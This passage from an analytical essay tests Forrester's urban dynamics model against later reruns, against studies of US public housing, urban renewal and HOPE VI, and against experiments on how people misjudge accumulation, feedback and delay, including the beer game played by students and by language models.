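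Stonebraker's smaller model keeps Forrester's main assumptions, so its agreement with the original shows that much of the detail was unnecessary, but not that the assumptions are true. If a model's structure matters more than its numbers, as Forrester held, then changing the structure is a more revealing test.

Jarzynka made one such change to the model's stock of housing for the underemployed. Forrester had included buildings that nobody could live in, so his city appears to have more than enough homes. She moved the unlivable buildings into a separate stock and kept the total time until demolition the same. This left the underemployed short of housing, which better matches the shortages and waiting lists in real cities. Fewer of them came to the city, and unemployment among them fell. The rest of the model's behaviour hardly changed.

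However, the new stock made a large difference to the results of slum clearance. When Jarzynka cleared 5 per cent of the unlivable buildings a year, instead of 5 per cent of all underemployed housing, most of the gains from demolition disappeared. The numbers of skilled and underemployed people both rose slightly, and little else changed.

Clearing derelict buildings frees land without taking anyone's home, so the comparison suggests that much of the benefit in Forrester's run came from leaving poor people fewer places to live, and less of it from the freed land. The evidence isn't conclusive, because 5 per cent of the derelict stock may be far fewer buildings than 5 per cent of all the housing in the class.

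Jarzynka then looked for a real city that the model could not reproduce, and chose Detroit. Detroit was close to Forrester's ideal city. It had built very little public housing, cleared slums, and zoned large tracts near transport for business, and its workforce was highly skilled. But the car companies moved to places with cheaper labour, their suppliers followed, and other businesses did not come. By the 1990s Detroit had 60,000 empty lots. Business construction in Forrester's model depends mainly on available land, and Detroit had plenty of it.

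Jarzynka thought racism was part of what the model lacked. Black residents of Detroit could not get federally insured mortgages or enter many apprenticeships, and the segregated schools their children attended had smaller budgets. Forrester's model divides the population into three economic classes but not by race, and Jarzynka used prejudice between classes as a rough substitute for racism. In the original model, a city with equal numbers of skilled and underemployed people is 80 per cent as attractive to skilled workers as a city with twice as many skilled people as underemployed. She lowered this to 50 per cent and gave managers the same aversion. Every group shrank by 10 per cent or more, and much of the land emptied.

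Jarzynka concluded that the result supported the model, because a small change had reproduced Detroit. But the result also weakens Forrester's claim that numerical values are secondary. One curve determined whether the city stayed full or emptied, and neither Forrester nor Jarzynka had data to base it on. Her substitute for discrimination also misses much of what she describes. It represents better-off people avoiding poor neighbors, but not Black workers losing a way out of poverty because a trade refused to train them.

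### Success for whom?

Kadanoff made a more basic objection in *From Simulation Model to Public Policy* (1971), that Forrester's main results follow from his goals. Forrester mostly looked at economic health, such as whether the city had new enterprise and whether its underemployed residents found work and moved up. Kadanoff argued that policies lead to quite different conclusions when scored by the city's attractiveness to each group, which counts housing as well as work.

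The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as the simplified city from the previous section shows. Its attractiveness is homes per household multiplied by jobs per household, and it starts with 100 homes, 100 jobs and 100 households. Suppose 25 homes take up as much land as 10 jobs.

| Measure | Build 25 homes and lose 10 jobs | Demolish 25 homes and gain 10 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attractiveness before anyone moves | 1.13 | 0.83 |
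| Households that move in or out | 6 move in | 9 move out |
| Attractiveness after migration | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jobs per household after migration | 0.85 | 1.21 |

Demolishing housing is the better choice for a mayor who wants as many jobs per household as possible. But it makes the city worse for its residents until nine households have left, whereas building housing makes the city better for them until six have arrived. If news about the city spreads as slowly as Forrester assumed, this difference could last for decades.

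Forrester denied that his method imposed values. He wrote that a modeller can include any consideration someone can state, and people can then judge the simulated outcomes by whatever standards they like. He rarely expected a single criterion to be enough. But he also claimed that policies with humanitarian motives often make a city worse from every class's viewpoint, and attractiveness is an obvious measure for checking that claim for the underemployed.

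Forrester had a better reply in his description of surplus housing as a "social trap". If newcomers misjudge their chances of finding work, their arrival does not prove that they are better off. A fair comparison would need to track how the people who moved fared, which none of these models does.

Garn and Wilson described Forrester's criteria as implicit. Jarzynka proposed alternatives, such as minimum living standards and who gains and loses from a policy. She admits to a bias in favour of public housing, because her grandmother lived in it for 22 years and paid $35 a month in rent. The housing allowed her grandmother to live on her own until she was 89. A retired widow needs neither a job nor a way into the skilled class, so Forrester's main measures would record almost none of this benefit.

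Averch and Levine raised a political version of the objection in *Two Models of the Urban Crisis* (1971), which compared Forrester's book with *The Unheavenly City* by the political scientist Edward Banfield. They wrote that Forrester's approach reduced national programmes to education and public understanding, while each city followed a laissez-faire policy to benefit "productive" economic forces. (The journal mistakenly attributed this comment to Forrester, and Averch and Levine had to publish a correction.) Forrester's plan does put business ahead of poor residents' immediate need for homes, but "laissez-faire" is not quite accurate because the city tears down houses every year.

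In Concord, the Massachusetts town where Forrester lived, existing residents set the goals. A group of them asked his team to help control growth, and Alfeld used simple models to discuss which disadvantages they would accept. The town bought up building plots along scenic roads and limited the expansion of its utilities. Between 1970 and 1990 its population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500, while the price of a three-bedroom house went from $42,500 to over $300,000. Alfeld wrote that residents found this increase acceptable in return for stopping growth, especially as only newcomers paid it. The participants had also wanted affordable homes for their own children, but in the models the town could not provide these without growing rapidly.

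Concord was a prosperous suburb, while *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City* (Rider, 1972) examined similar restrictions in a large city. Rider started from Forrester's model and built an economic model of New York's housing market, using the city's own data on housing stock, rents, operating expenses and returns on capital. Over a range of parameters, restricting new construction and demolishing more slum housing drove the poor out, because they could no longer find adequate homes. This agreed with Forrester, but the policy had little effect on the availability of jobs, upward mobility or the number of skilled workers who moved in.

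Rider's result separates two effects that occur together in Forrester's revived city: poor people leave and opportunity arrives. A model of the housing market is a better guide to whether poor people would leave than to whether opportunity would arrive, so the result does not prove that jobs would fail to appear. But it does mean that a smaller poor population is not evidence of success, since the policy could reduce the number of poor people in the city without helping anyone out of poverty.

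### Which findings hold up

Forrester's point about migration holds up best. If people can move freely, newcomers will get some of a local programme's benefits whatever numbers his model uses, though how much existing residents lose depends on those numbers.

Forrester's claim that low-cost housing cannot revive a city without jobs also held up fairly well in Jarzynka's reruns of the model. Whether the housing does harm depends on the city and the goals. Forrester's city already had surplus homes, so it could gain little from more, but a city with a housing shortage would get some benefit to weigh against the lost jobs. To call the programme a failure there, one would also have to value jobs more than living space.

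The case against training and job creation is weaker, because it depended on looking at a single city. Kadanoff and Weinblatt found that training worked when every central city adopted it, and that providing jobs could work in a national economy. Forrester's results gave Congress little reason to reject either policy.

Demolition has the most mixed record. It remained effective in Kadanoff and Weinblatt's model of all central cities, did very little in Jarzynka's version, and removed the poor without bringing many jobs in Rider's model of New York. White, Dajani and Wright concluded in *System Dynamics Approach to Urban Planning* (1974) that the model did not accurately represent a city, though they saw great potential in simulating social systems. On this evidence, a city had good reason to protect its industrial land, as Lowell did, but not to demolish habitable homes.

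## Does subsidised housing cause real neighbourhoods to decline?

The United States built about 1.4 million public housing units between the 1930s and the 1970s. Since the early 1990s a federal programme called HOPE VI has paid for the demolition or removal of roughly 30 per cent of them, according to *Building Segregation* (Bressler, 2025). Economists have used both the construction and the demolition to measure the effects of subsidised housing, but most of their studies address a different question from Forrester's.

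In Forrester's model, low-cost housing harms a whole city by attracting poor people from elsewhere and by occupying land that employers could use. Comparing two neighbourhoods in the same city can't detect this harm, because it would affect both. Testing the mechanism requires comparisons between cities or counties, or direct evidence on migration and land. Neighbourhood studies can show whether a project harmed the streets around it, and studies that follow tenants can show whether living in the project harmed the tenants.

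### Where cities put the projects

Public housing is in poor neighbourhoods partly because officials chose to build it there. Bressler collected the locations and completion dates of over 8,000 projects and linked them to census tracts, areas of a few thousand people. In a sample covering 47 metropolitan areas, 12.6 per cent of tracts received a project between 1941 and 1973. With other characteristics held constant, a tract was 4.4 percentage points more likely to receive one if its unemployment in 1940 was one standard deviation higher, and 3.6 points more likely if its Black share of residents was one standard deviation higher.

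Politics as well as need influenced where projects were built. After the Housing Act of 1954, the Philadelphia Housing Authority proposed 21 projects and cancelled many of them when white residents objected. Bressler identified 12 neighbourhoods where the authority had proposed a project but never built one. These neighbourhoods had very few Black residents and lower unemployment than those that got projects.

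A simple comparison with the rest of the city therefore overstates the harm. Suppose incomes in a neighbourhood were 20 per cent below the city's average when a project opened and 28 per cent below it ten years later. Someone who looked only at the later figure would blame the project for the whole gap, although most of it was there at the start. Even the extra 8 points might have appeared without the project if the area was already declining.

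To deal with this, Bressler paired each tract that received a project with one in the same county that didn't. The paired tracts had similar populations, racial composition, incomes, rents and unemployment over the previous two decades. Pairing cannot remove differences that the census doesn't record, such as residents' political influence. If authorities built where people were too weak to object, those places may also have lost out on schools and street repairs, in which case the estimates would still exaggerate the harm from the projects.

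### Did public housing harm whole cities?

Shester (2013), in *The Local Economic Effects of Public Housing in the United States, 1940–1970*, used US county data. In 1970, communities with a lot of public housing had lower family incomes and property values than others, and a higher percentage of low-income families. She found no negative effects in 1950 or 1960. According to Boston Review, the effects in those years seemed positive, and she did not attribute the later change to newly built projects.

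Shester's county-level finding is the best evidence for Forrester among these studies. A county is closer in scale to his model than a neighbourhood is, and he expected the damage to appear late because news of cheap housing spreads slowly. Shester attributes part of the 1970 effect to a decline in human capital (people's education and skills), which would happen if unskilled people moved in and skilled people left.

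It would also happen if skilled people left and nobody moved in. Shester found lower population density in the same communities, which is easier to explain by departures than by a large influx of poor people. Bressler notes that working-class families were leaving public housing in this period because they could buy homes in the suburbs. If projects that had done no harm by 1960 were doing harm by 1970, the reason may be that conditions inside them had changed rather than that news of them had finally reached other cities.

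Forrester's preferred policy of clearing old housing and encouraging new industry roughly resembles urban renewal, a US programme that ran from 1949 to 1974. The federal government helped cities to clear and redevelop run-down areas, repair buildings and enforce building codes. In *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States*, Collins and Shester (2011) estimated the programme's effects on cities' incomes, property values, employment, poverty and population. They used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much renewal a city undertook but should not otherwise affect its economy. The estimated effects were generally positive and large enough to matter.

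In *The Economic Effects of Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal* (2010), the same two researchers report that changes in cities' demographic composition do not explain the gains. This partly answers the suspicion that renewal improved a city's averages by driving poor people out. They also caution that the results do not show the programme was fair or the best available. The findings support redevelopment but can't isolate the effect of demolition, because cities did several things at once and often built public housing on the cleared land.

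### Migrants and employers

Forrester's mechanism depends on poor people moving from one city to another because the second has more low-cost housing. A direct test would follow poor households that move between cities and compare the housing available in the places they left and the places they chose. None of the studies in this section does that. The vacancy-chain research that Jarzynka cited found that most movers were local, but it does not measure how strongly a large public programme attracts people.

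*Knock, knock* (Odayappan, 2026) comes closer, comparing Massachusetts towns where large mixed-income developments opened between 2002 and 2019 under a state law known as Chapter 40B with similar towns. The populations of the towns that received the developments rose and stayed higher. So people do move to a municipality that adds homes, but these developments also housed people who were not poor, and the newcomers may have come from a neighbouring town.

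The newcomers did not strain local budgets the way they do in Forrester's model. New tax revenue of more than $2,000 per head in the first three years offset the cost of serving them, without large increases in tax rates on existing buildings. Odayappan found no lasting effect on the towns' bond ratings and no measurable change in class sizes or arrest rates. A town that gains only very poor residents might do worse.

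Chicago's housing authority demolished over 21,000 public housing units between 1995 and 2010. If the projects had been keeping businesses out, some should have moved onto the cleared land. Almagro, Chyn and Stuart (2023), in *The Welfare and Distributional Consequences of Neighborhood Change*, report that in 2010 businesses occupied 8 per cent of the lots, housing occupied 40 per cent, and 38 per cent were vacant. Five years later, 35 per cent were still vacant. The authority had planned mixed-income housing for these sites, so employers may have had little chance to buy them. But a shortage of land was evidently not the main obstacle to business in these neighbourhoods.

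On this evidence, dense public housing had probably harmed some counties by 1970. It is still unclear whether it did so by attracting poor migrants, and little evidence supports the claim that it crowded out employers.

### The streets around a project

In Bressler's paired comparisons, the neighbourhoods that received projects declined relative to the matched tracts. Median income fell by 9.5 per cent in the first decade and by 15.3 per cent by the third. Rents were 10.1 per cent lower by the third decade.

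These figures do not mean that residents became poorer by the same amount. The population of the project neighbourhoods rose by about 15 per cent, mostly because of new tenants, who had to have low incomes to qualify. If 15 households earning $10,000 each join 100 households earning $30,000 each, average income falls by about 9 per cent, even though nobody earns less.

The makeup of the population explains only part of the decline. The population outside the projects also shrank, and children from poor families who grew up in these neighbourhoods later moved up the income ladder less than those in the matched neighbourhoods. The Housing Act of 1937 aimed more at clearing slums and redeveloping the areas than at adding homes. The mid-century projects backfired as a way to revive their own neighbourhoods.

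The damage did not spread far. In adjoining tracts within a kilometre of a project, median income fell by 2.7 per cent in the first decade and 4.8 per cent in the second, and later estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Bressler found no effect on nearby rents and, on average, no large change in racial composition. But white residents left neighbourhoods that had been 1 to 12 per cent Black beforehand, which suggests that projects hastened white flight in some places but did not cause it generally.

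More recent subsidised housing has different effects. Since 1986 the main federal programme for building it has been the Low Income Housing Tax Credit, which goes to private developers who limit rents and reserve homes for people below an income ceiling. Diamond and McQuade (2019), in *Who Wants Affordable Housing in Their Backyard*, found that these developments reduced crime and raised nearby house prices by 6.5 per cent in low-income neighbourhoods, but lowered prices by 2.5 per cent in higher-income ones.

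Developers choose neighbourhoods deliberately, but according to Diamond and McQuade's 2015 draft, the exact plot depends largely on what happens to be for sale and which applications win funding. The draft therefore compares price changes very close to a site with those slightly further away, using about 16 million home sales in 129 counties. It reports effects for homes within a tenth of a mile. It defines the poorer areas as those with median incomes below $26,000 and the richer ones as those above $54,000. In the richer areas, prices fell only where minorities made up less than half of the population.

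The price increase is good evidence that people found the poorer streets more attractive after construction. It can't show that the city as a whole gained, because the higher-income buyers may have moved from elsewhere in it. Still, if low-cost homes always made a neighbourhood decline, the decline should have been easiest to find within a tenth of a mile of them, but in poor areas the effect at that distance was positive.

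### Who gained when Chicago demolished its projects?

*Moved to Opportunity* (Chyn, 2018) compares children from the same Chicago housing developments after the housing authority demolished some badly maintained buildings and left others nearby untouched. Families in the condemned buildings had to leave and received vouchers, which subsidise rent in private housing. Because they had been similar to families in the remaining buildings, later differences between the two groups of children should reflect the move. According to Dartmouth's summary of the paper, the displaced children did better in work and schooling and on measures of crime, and were less likely to drop out of high school.

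An earlier Chicago study of school achievement by Brian Jacob (2004) is less favourable to demolition. Bressler groups it with research suggesting that living in public housing had neutral or positive effects.

The Moving to Opportunity experiment, which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran with about 4,600 families, points the same way as Chyn's results. It ran in five cities from 1994 to 1998 and tested the effect of helping families leave high-poverty projects (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016, *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*). J-PAL's *Moving to Opportunity* reports that young children who moved to areas with less poverty did better later in life. Diamond and McQuade's draft puts the gain in a child's future earnings at about $100,000 in present value.

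Both studies show that living among concentrated poverty is bad for children. They do not show that subsidised housing is bad for them, because a voucher is also a housing subsidy. The families moved from a subsidised home in a very poor area to another subsidised home, usually in a better area.

The demolitions also affected people who had never lived in the projects. Blanco (2022), in *Pecuniary Effects of Public Housing Demolitions*, compared Chicago tracts near the demolitions with a weighted combination of tracts in distant parts of the city. House prices near the demolitions rose by about 20 per cent over ten years. Blanco calculated that the loss of housing could not fully explain the increase, so part of it may have come from the area becoming more pleasant. The projects had probably depressed their surroundings more than Bressler's national averages suggest. But HOPE VI selected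 the most distressed projects, so the results may not apply to public housing generally.

Almagro and colleagues modelled how households in the Chicago area choose neighbourhoods to estimate who gained and who lost from the demolition of public housing. In their 2023 version, demolition raised rents by 13.8 per cent in neighbourhoods that lost public housing and by 1.9 per cent in the others. Homeowners gained from higher prices, while renters in every racial group lost. The table shows the net effects, measured as an equivalent change in annual rent.

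| Households | Gain or loss per year |
| --- | --- |
| White, not poor | +$230 |
| Black, poor | −$75 |
| Hispanic, poor | −$41 |
| All three racial groups, at every income | +$127 |

A newer version of this work, *Urban Renewal and Inequality*, adds administrative records that follow the displaced tenants. It reports large welfare losses from the demolitions, mainly because displacement harmed tenants and vouchers only partly compensated them. The gains went mostly to higher-income homeowners. The positive average in the earlier version should therefore carry little weight.

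These results are compatible with Chyn's. A parent may lose a home, neighbours and a manageable rent, while the child earns more twenty years later. Demolition helped many displaced children and the owners of nearby houses, but it harmed displaced adults and renters across the city. Forrester foresaw the housing shortage but considered it necessary for helping poor residents into better work.

### Rebuilding the neighbourhood

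Most HOPE VI money went to projects that cities rebuilt as a mixture of subsidised and market-rate homes. In *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) studied 262 such developments, which cost $17 billion in public and private funds. They used tax records to follow individuals and compared the developments with similar distressed projects that did not receive the money.

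The average household income of adults in the rebuilt neighbourhoods rose by 45 per cent relative to the comparison group. The incomes of adults who had lived in the projects beforehand did not change. All of the increase came from a change in who lived there, so an official who saw only the neighbourhood's statistics would have wrongly credited the programme with raising residents' earnings.

*Neighborhood Revitalization and Residential Sorting* (Staiger, Palloni and Voorheis, 2024) compares neighbourhoods that won HOPE VI grants with those that applied and never received one. Fifteen years after an award, the poverty rate was 8 percentage points lower in the winning neighbourhoods. But 74 per cent of the original public housing tenants had moved to another neighbourhood within five years. About three-quarters of those who left would have moved anyway, because poor renters move often.

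Displaced families spread out across their cities, and Staiger and colleagues estimate that these families raised the poverty rate in their new neighbourhoods by at most 0.3 percentage points. The programme did not change the citywide poverty rate. Adults in HOPE VI did not move up economically as the original residents of Forrester's revived city did. However, the programme is an imperfect test because cities replaced the lost public housing with vouchers, and so did not reduce the total supply of subsidised homes.

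Children who moved into the rebuilt public housing did benefit. They earned 16 per cent more in early adulthood than children in comparable unrenovated projects, and were 17 per cent more likely to attend college. Boys were 20 per cent less likely to go to prison or jail.

To check whether the programme had simply attracted more promising families, Chetty and colleagues compared children who had spent different numbers of years in the same project, including siblings who had moved in at different ages. Each year in a rebuilt project raised a child's later household income by 2.77 per cent relative to a year in an unrenovated one. Over the average stay of five years, that comes to 14 per cent, close to the simpler estimate.

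The same subsidised tenancy thus affected children quite differently depending on the neighbourhood, which is hard to explain if the subsidy itself causes the harm.

### What went wrong in the old projects?

Mid-century public housing increased the supply of cheap homes, but other features of it could also have caused decline. Cities concentrated very poor tenants in one place, often in cheaply built blocks, and then failed to maintain the buildings. Forrester's argument is about the supply of homes, so a project that failed for these other reasons is not evidence for it.

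HOPE VI provides the best evidence on concentration. Chetty and colleagues found that children gained most when their peers within a mile of the project came from higher-income families. Children with the poorest peers gained nothing, even though they had new buildings too. Children in rebuilt projects also did better than those in projects that cities partly demolished but did not rebuild, so demolition alone was not enough. After rebuilding, residents spent more time in the surrounding area, and nearby high schools had more friendships between rich and poor children. Isolation from better-off neighbours seems to have harmed children more than poor housing did.

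Tenant selection made the isolation worse. Early projects housed working families. Later, local authorities tightened income limits, federal rules gave priority to the neediest applicants, and families who could afford a suburban house left. By 1995 the average income of public housing tenants was 16 per cent of the median for their area, according to a source cited in *New Deal Ruins*, a history of the programme's dismantling. Tax-credit housing can accept tenants with incomes up to 60 per cent of the local median. This higher limit may partly explain why Diamond and McQuade found improvement near such housing, although the buildings are also newer and privately owned.

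Design probably mattered less than its reputation suggests. Congress limited construction costs, and housing officials wanted to avoid competing with private landlords, so they built austere projects that deteriorated quickly. *New Deal Ruins* summarises the historian D. Bradford Hunt's argument that fear of political opposition over costs caused much of the later decline. New York also had high-rise projects but demolished none of them through HOPE VI. Bressler cites scholars who consider its housing authority unusually effective at handling the problems that ruined projects elsewhere, so tall buildings are evidently manageable if they are looked after.

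Bressler's history attributes the disrepair of public housing in many cities in the 1960s and 1970s to poorer tenants combined with inadequate funding. Pruitt-Igoe in St. Louis opened in 1954 as a model development. As maintenance money ran out and middle-class residents left, vandalism and crime spread, and the city demolished it in 1972. Disrepair and departures form a reinforcing loop, in which tenants who can afford to leave do so, those who remain can pay less towards repairs, and the buildings get worse. Forrester would have recognised the pattern, but this loop runs through the management of the buildings, and paying for maintenance could break it without making homes scarce. The loop could also plausibly explain why Shester found harm in 1970 but not in 1960, though her study does not settle the matter.

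The studies don't show exactly how much each problem contributed, because the worst projects usually had all of them. But they give reason to doubt that the supply of affordable homes caused the decline. When Chicago demolished homes without replacing most of them, rents rose even in neighbourhoods that had never had a project. In the 2023 model by Almagro and colleagues, poor minority households avoided losses once the city rebuilt more than an additional 20 per cent of the demolished units.

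## Do people misjudge accumulation, feedback and delay?

Forrester's claim that people misjudge systems can be tested independently of what happened to any housing project. Experimenters have done this by asking people to interpret or run a small system. John Sterman of MIT designed several of the best-known tests.

### A store that keeps filling

The simplest test has one stock, one inflow and one outflow, with no feedback or delay. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed people how many customers entered and left a department store each minute. They asked when the most people entered, when the most left, and when the store held the most and the fewest people. The flows below come from their twelve-minute version. The last column assumes that 20 people were inside at the start.

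| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net change | In the store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 26 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 27 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | 29 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 30 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 30 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | 21 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | 17 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | 8 |

Arrivals peak at 14 people in minute 4 and then drop to 9, but the store keeps filling for two more minutes because fewer than 9 people are leaving. It starts to empty only in minute 8, when departures overtake arrivals. A stock rises whenever its inflow exceeds its outflow, even if the inflow is falling. On a graph, the store is fullest where the curves for arrivals and departures cross, so readers can find that point without arithmetic.

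Cronin and colleagues first gave a thirty-minute version to 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT, all of whom had taken calculus. About 95 per cent correctly identified when the most people entered and left, but only 44 per cent could tell when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to choose the minute with the largest net inflow as the fullest (minute 2 in the table) and the minute with the largest net outflow as the emptiest (minute 9). The researchers call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock's graph looks like the graph of its flows.

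Booth Sweeney and Sterman had found something similar in 2000. According to Cronin and colleagues, the pair gave graduate students graphs of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to sketch the water level. Fewer than half got it right, although the flows followed simple patterns.

In a later experiment, 282 MIT students each sketched the number of people in the store for one of eight patterns of flow. When both flows were constant and more people left than entered, 83 per cent drew the correct falling line. When the inflow followed an S-shaped curve above a constant outflow, only 19 per cent were right. So most of these students knew that a store empties when more people leave than enter, but they had trouble applying the rule to flows that change.

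### Ordering beer

The beer distribution game adds feedback, delay and other people. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills orders from the position below in the chain and decides how much to order from the one above, except that the factory manager decides how much to brew. Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of unfilled orders costs $1. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers want.

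In the beer distribution game, customers buy four cases a week until week 5, and eight a week from then on. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published in a journal in 1989) analysed eleven games with 44 players, including students, executives from various firms and senior managers of a computer company. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Stocks ran out, backlogs built up, and then far too much beer arrived. The swings lasted about 21 weeks.

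Sterman found that a simple rule accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in players' orders:

Orders = D + α(T − S − βL), or zero if this is negative

D is the demand the player expects, S is the player's stock minus any backlog, L is the beer already on order and T is a target. The player orders a fraction α of any shortfall each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The shop owner in the first section, whose shelf swung between 80 and 140 crates, had an α of 1 and a β of 0.

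The best value of β, the fraction of the beer on order that a player took into account, was 1, but the average player's was 0.34. One factory manager ignored the beer on order (β = 0) and ordered about two-thirds of any shortage each week (α = 0.65), which meant ordering for the same shortage three weeks in a row before any of the beer arrived. This factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, although its distributor never ordered more than 20. On another team, the distributor's orders reached 50, but the factory manager fully counted the beer on order and slightly reduced the swing.

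After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch customer demand. Most drew it rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. They blamed customers for swings that their own teams of four had produced, and many thought they mainly needed better forecasts. This resembles Forrester's account of managers who fight a problem that their policies cause.

Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simulated benchmark, but the benchmark had advantages the players lacked. Sterman searched for the settings that minimized costs in this particular game, and assumed sensible managers in all four positions. Players had one attempt and could not know what their teammates would do. A wholesaler who expects the distributor to run out, for example, has some reason to order early. The estimates of β are therefore stronger evidence of a mistake than the costs are.

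Production in the American economy also swings more widely the further an industry is from the consumer. Sterman suggested that competing firms together overbuild because they don't know about each other's pending orders and investments. He did not think it credible that real managers forget their own orders. If he was right, the cause is missing information, and a manager with perfect intuition would have the same trouble.

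### Fish, lichen and stronger feedback

In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Erling Moxnes made each of 83 people, mostly from Norway's fishing sector, the sole owner of a simulated fish stock. This removed economists' usual explanation for overfishing, that a boat that holds back from a shared stock leaves more fish for its rivals. On average, the participants still built up 60 per cent more fishing capacity than they needed and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level.

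Moxnes (1996), in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, had people set reindeer quotas in a district where earlier herds had badly overgrazed the lichen. All of them erred towards overgrazing. The arithmetic is the same as in the store. Suppose the lichen grows by 50 tonnes a year and the herd eats 80. Cutting the herd by a quarter is painful for the owner, but the remaining animals still eat 60 tonnes, so the lichen keeps shrinking. Sparse lichen also grows more slowly, so the next cut has to be bigger.

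In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had people keep a stock on target while their own actions altered the disturbance pushing it off. They did worse as this feedback became stronger, whether it worked for or against them. Diehl could not show that the length of the delay mattered, though many other experiments have found that delays hurt performance. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) also found that feedback strength affected performance. These results are good support for Forrester, because the same people might manage a system well until its feedback becomes strong.

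### What helps, and how much of the failure is in the test

Giving students an incentive did not improve their performance on the department store task. Cronin and colleagues told one group of undergraduates that they could leave as soon as all their answers were right, but would otherwise have to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16 per cent of this group correctly identified when the store was fullest, compared with 19 per cent of students without the incentive.

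People improved slowly when told that their answers were wrong. By the sixth attempt just over 80 per cent had the right answer, and the rest never found it. Some of the improvement may have come from ruling out wrong answers, since only a few points on the graph stand out.

Practice improves scores but doesn't necessarily improve understanding. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), Paich and Sterman had people manage a simulated market repeatedly. The players' average results improved, but complex feedback harmed experienced players' results as much as beginners'.

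Education probably helps somewhat. Only about half of the highly trained MIT graduate students could tell from line graphs when the store was fullest, but fewer than a fifth of the undergraduates at George Mason University could. These groups differed in much more than schooling, however.

The failures may also reflect how the task was presented. Shopkeepers can see how full a store is, and people rarely have to work it out from a graph of arrivals and departures. A line graph with sharp peaks may lead people to pick a peak instead of comparing the two lines. The questions may also mislead people. Many participants answered that it was impossible to determine when the store was fullest or emptiest, perhaps because the task did not say how many people were inside at the start.

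The data from Cronin and colleagues partly support this reading. The researchers gave different groups the twelve-minute version as a line graph, a bar chart, a table or plain text.

| Format | Correct on when the store was fullest | Share of wrong answers that chose the largest net inflow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line graph | 52% | 44% |
| Bar chart | 69% | 16% |
| Table | 54% | 3% |
| Text | 47% | 6% |

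The correlation heuristic nearly disappeared when people saw no peaks, so it seems to depend heavily on the picture. But people who read the table or the text did no better overall, because they made other mistakes. About half of the wrong answers were that the answer couldn't be determined. The bar chart may have helped, but with about 64 people in each group, the improvement could be due to chance.

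Cronin and colleagues also replaced the store with a bathtub or two cars, and concluded that a familiar setting made no difference. Each group had only 13 to 18 people. With the cars, 38 per cent found the maximum, compared with 22 per cent with the store, and a study this small can't rule out a real improvement of that size.

Students did better when they were first asked to work out the number of people in a store with 10 arrivals and 5 departures a minute. This exercise raised the share who then found the maximum on a new graph from 8 to 27 per cent. Nearly half of the students got the exercise itself wrong, mostly by writing 5 for every minute instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. A confusing graph can't easily explain that mistake. Among those who got the exercise right, 53 per cent found the maximum.

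Other changes to the presentation also look promising. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* added an interactive program to the reindeer task so that people could explore how lichen grows before they set quotas. Initial results suggest that they made smaller errors from the first trial. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* replicated the poor performance on the department store task with 400 people and identified several factors that changed their answers. In the beer game, Croson and Donohue (2006) let players see inventories along the whole chain. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), this reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

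People do misjudge accumulation, feedback and delay, but how badly depends on how the problem is presented to them. This matters for Forrester's argument because the same officials may make better decisions if their government shows them the right stocks or lets them try a policy in a simple simulation.

### Language models in the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put language models in all four positions of the beer game and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Many older models did much worse than the students. Without special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33 per cent below the students' and Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, had costs 77 per cent below. With a spending limit and shared data on customer demand, the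 lowest costs were about 80 per cent below the students'.

The averages conceal large differences between runs of the same game.

| Model, without special help | Average cost over 30 runs | Cost of the worst run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |

Long and colleagues examined the orders Qwen-3 4B placed in 30 runs with identical customer demand. The retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and the factory's differed a lot, and the differences grew as the game went on. Taking a majority vote among 10 or 100 answers for each order did not help. The researchers attribute this to bad ordering policies, such as overreacting to backlogs or neglecting beer already on order, which Sterman had seen in people. Further training that rewarded low costs for the whole chain made the models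 much more reliable.

They also tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528. The results show that a model can beat students on average and still occasionally run a supply chain very badly. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't measure what the strongest current models can do.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the game to imitate human teams, with language models playing shallow and deep thinkers. A model's panicked decisions in such a simulation may be good imitations of human ones, so its score is weak evidence of its own ability.

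### Too much, too late, or the wrong way?

In most of the mistakes in these experiments, people pushed a system in the right direction but went too far, whereas Forrester warned about people pushing in the wrong direction. Beer game players who ran short were right to order more, but they ordered too much. Moxnes's subjects started with an untouched fish stock, so they were right to invest in boats, but they didn't stop in time.

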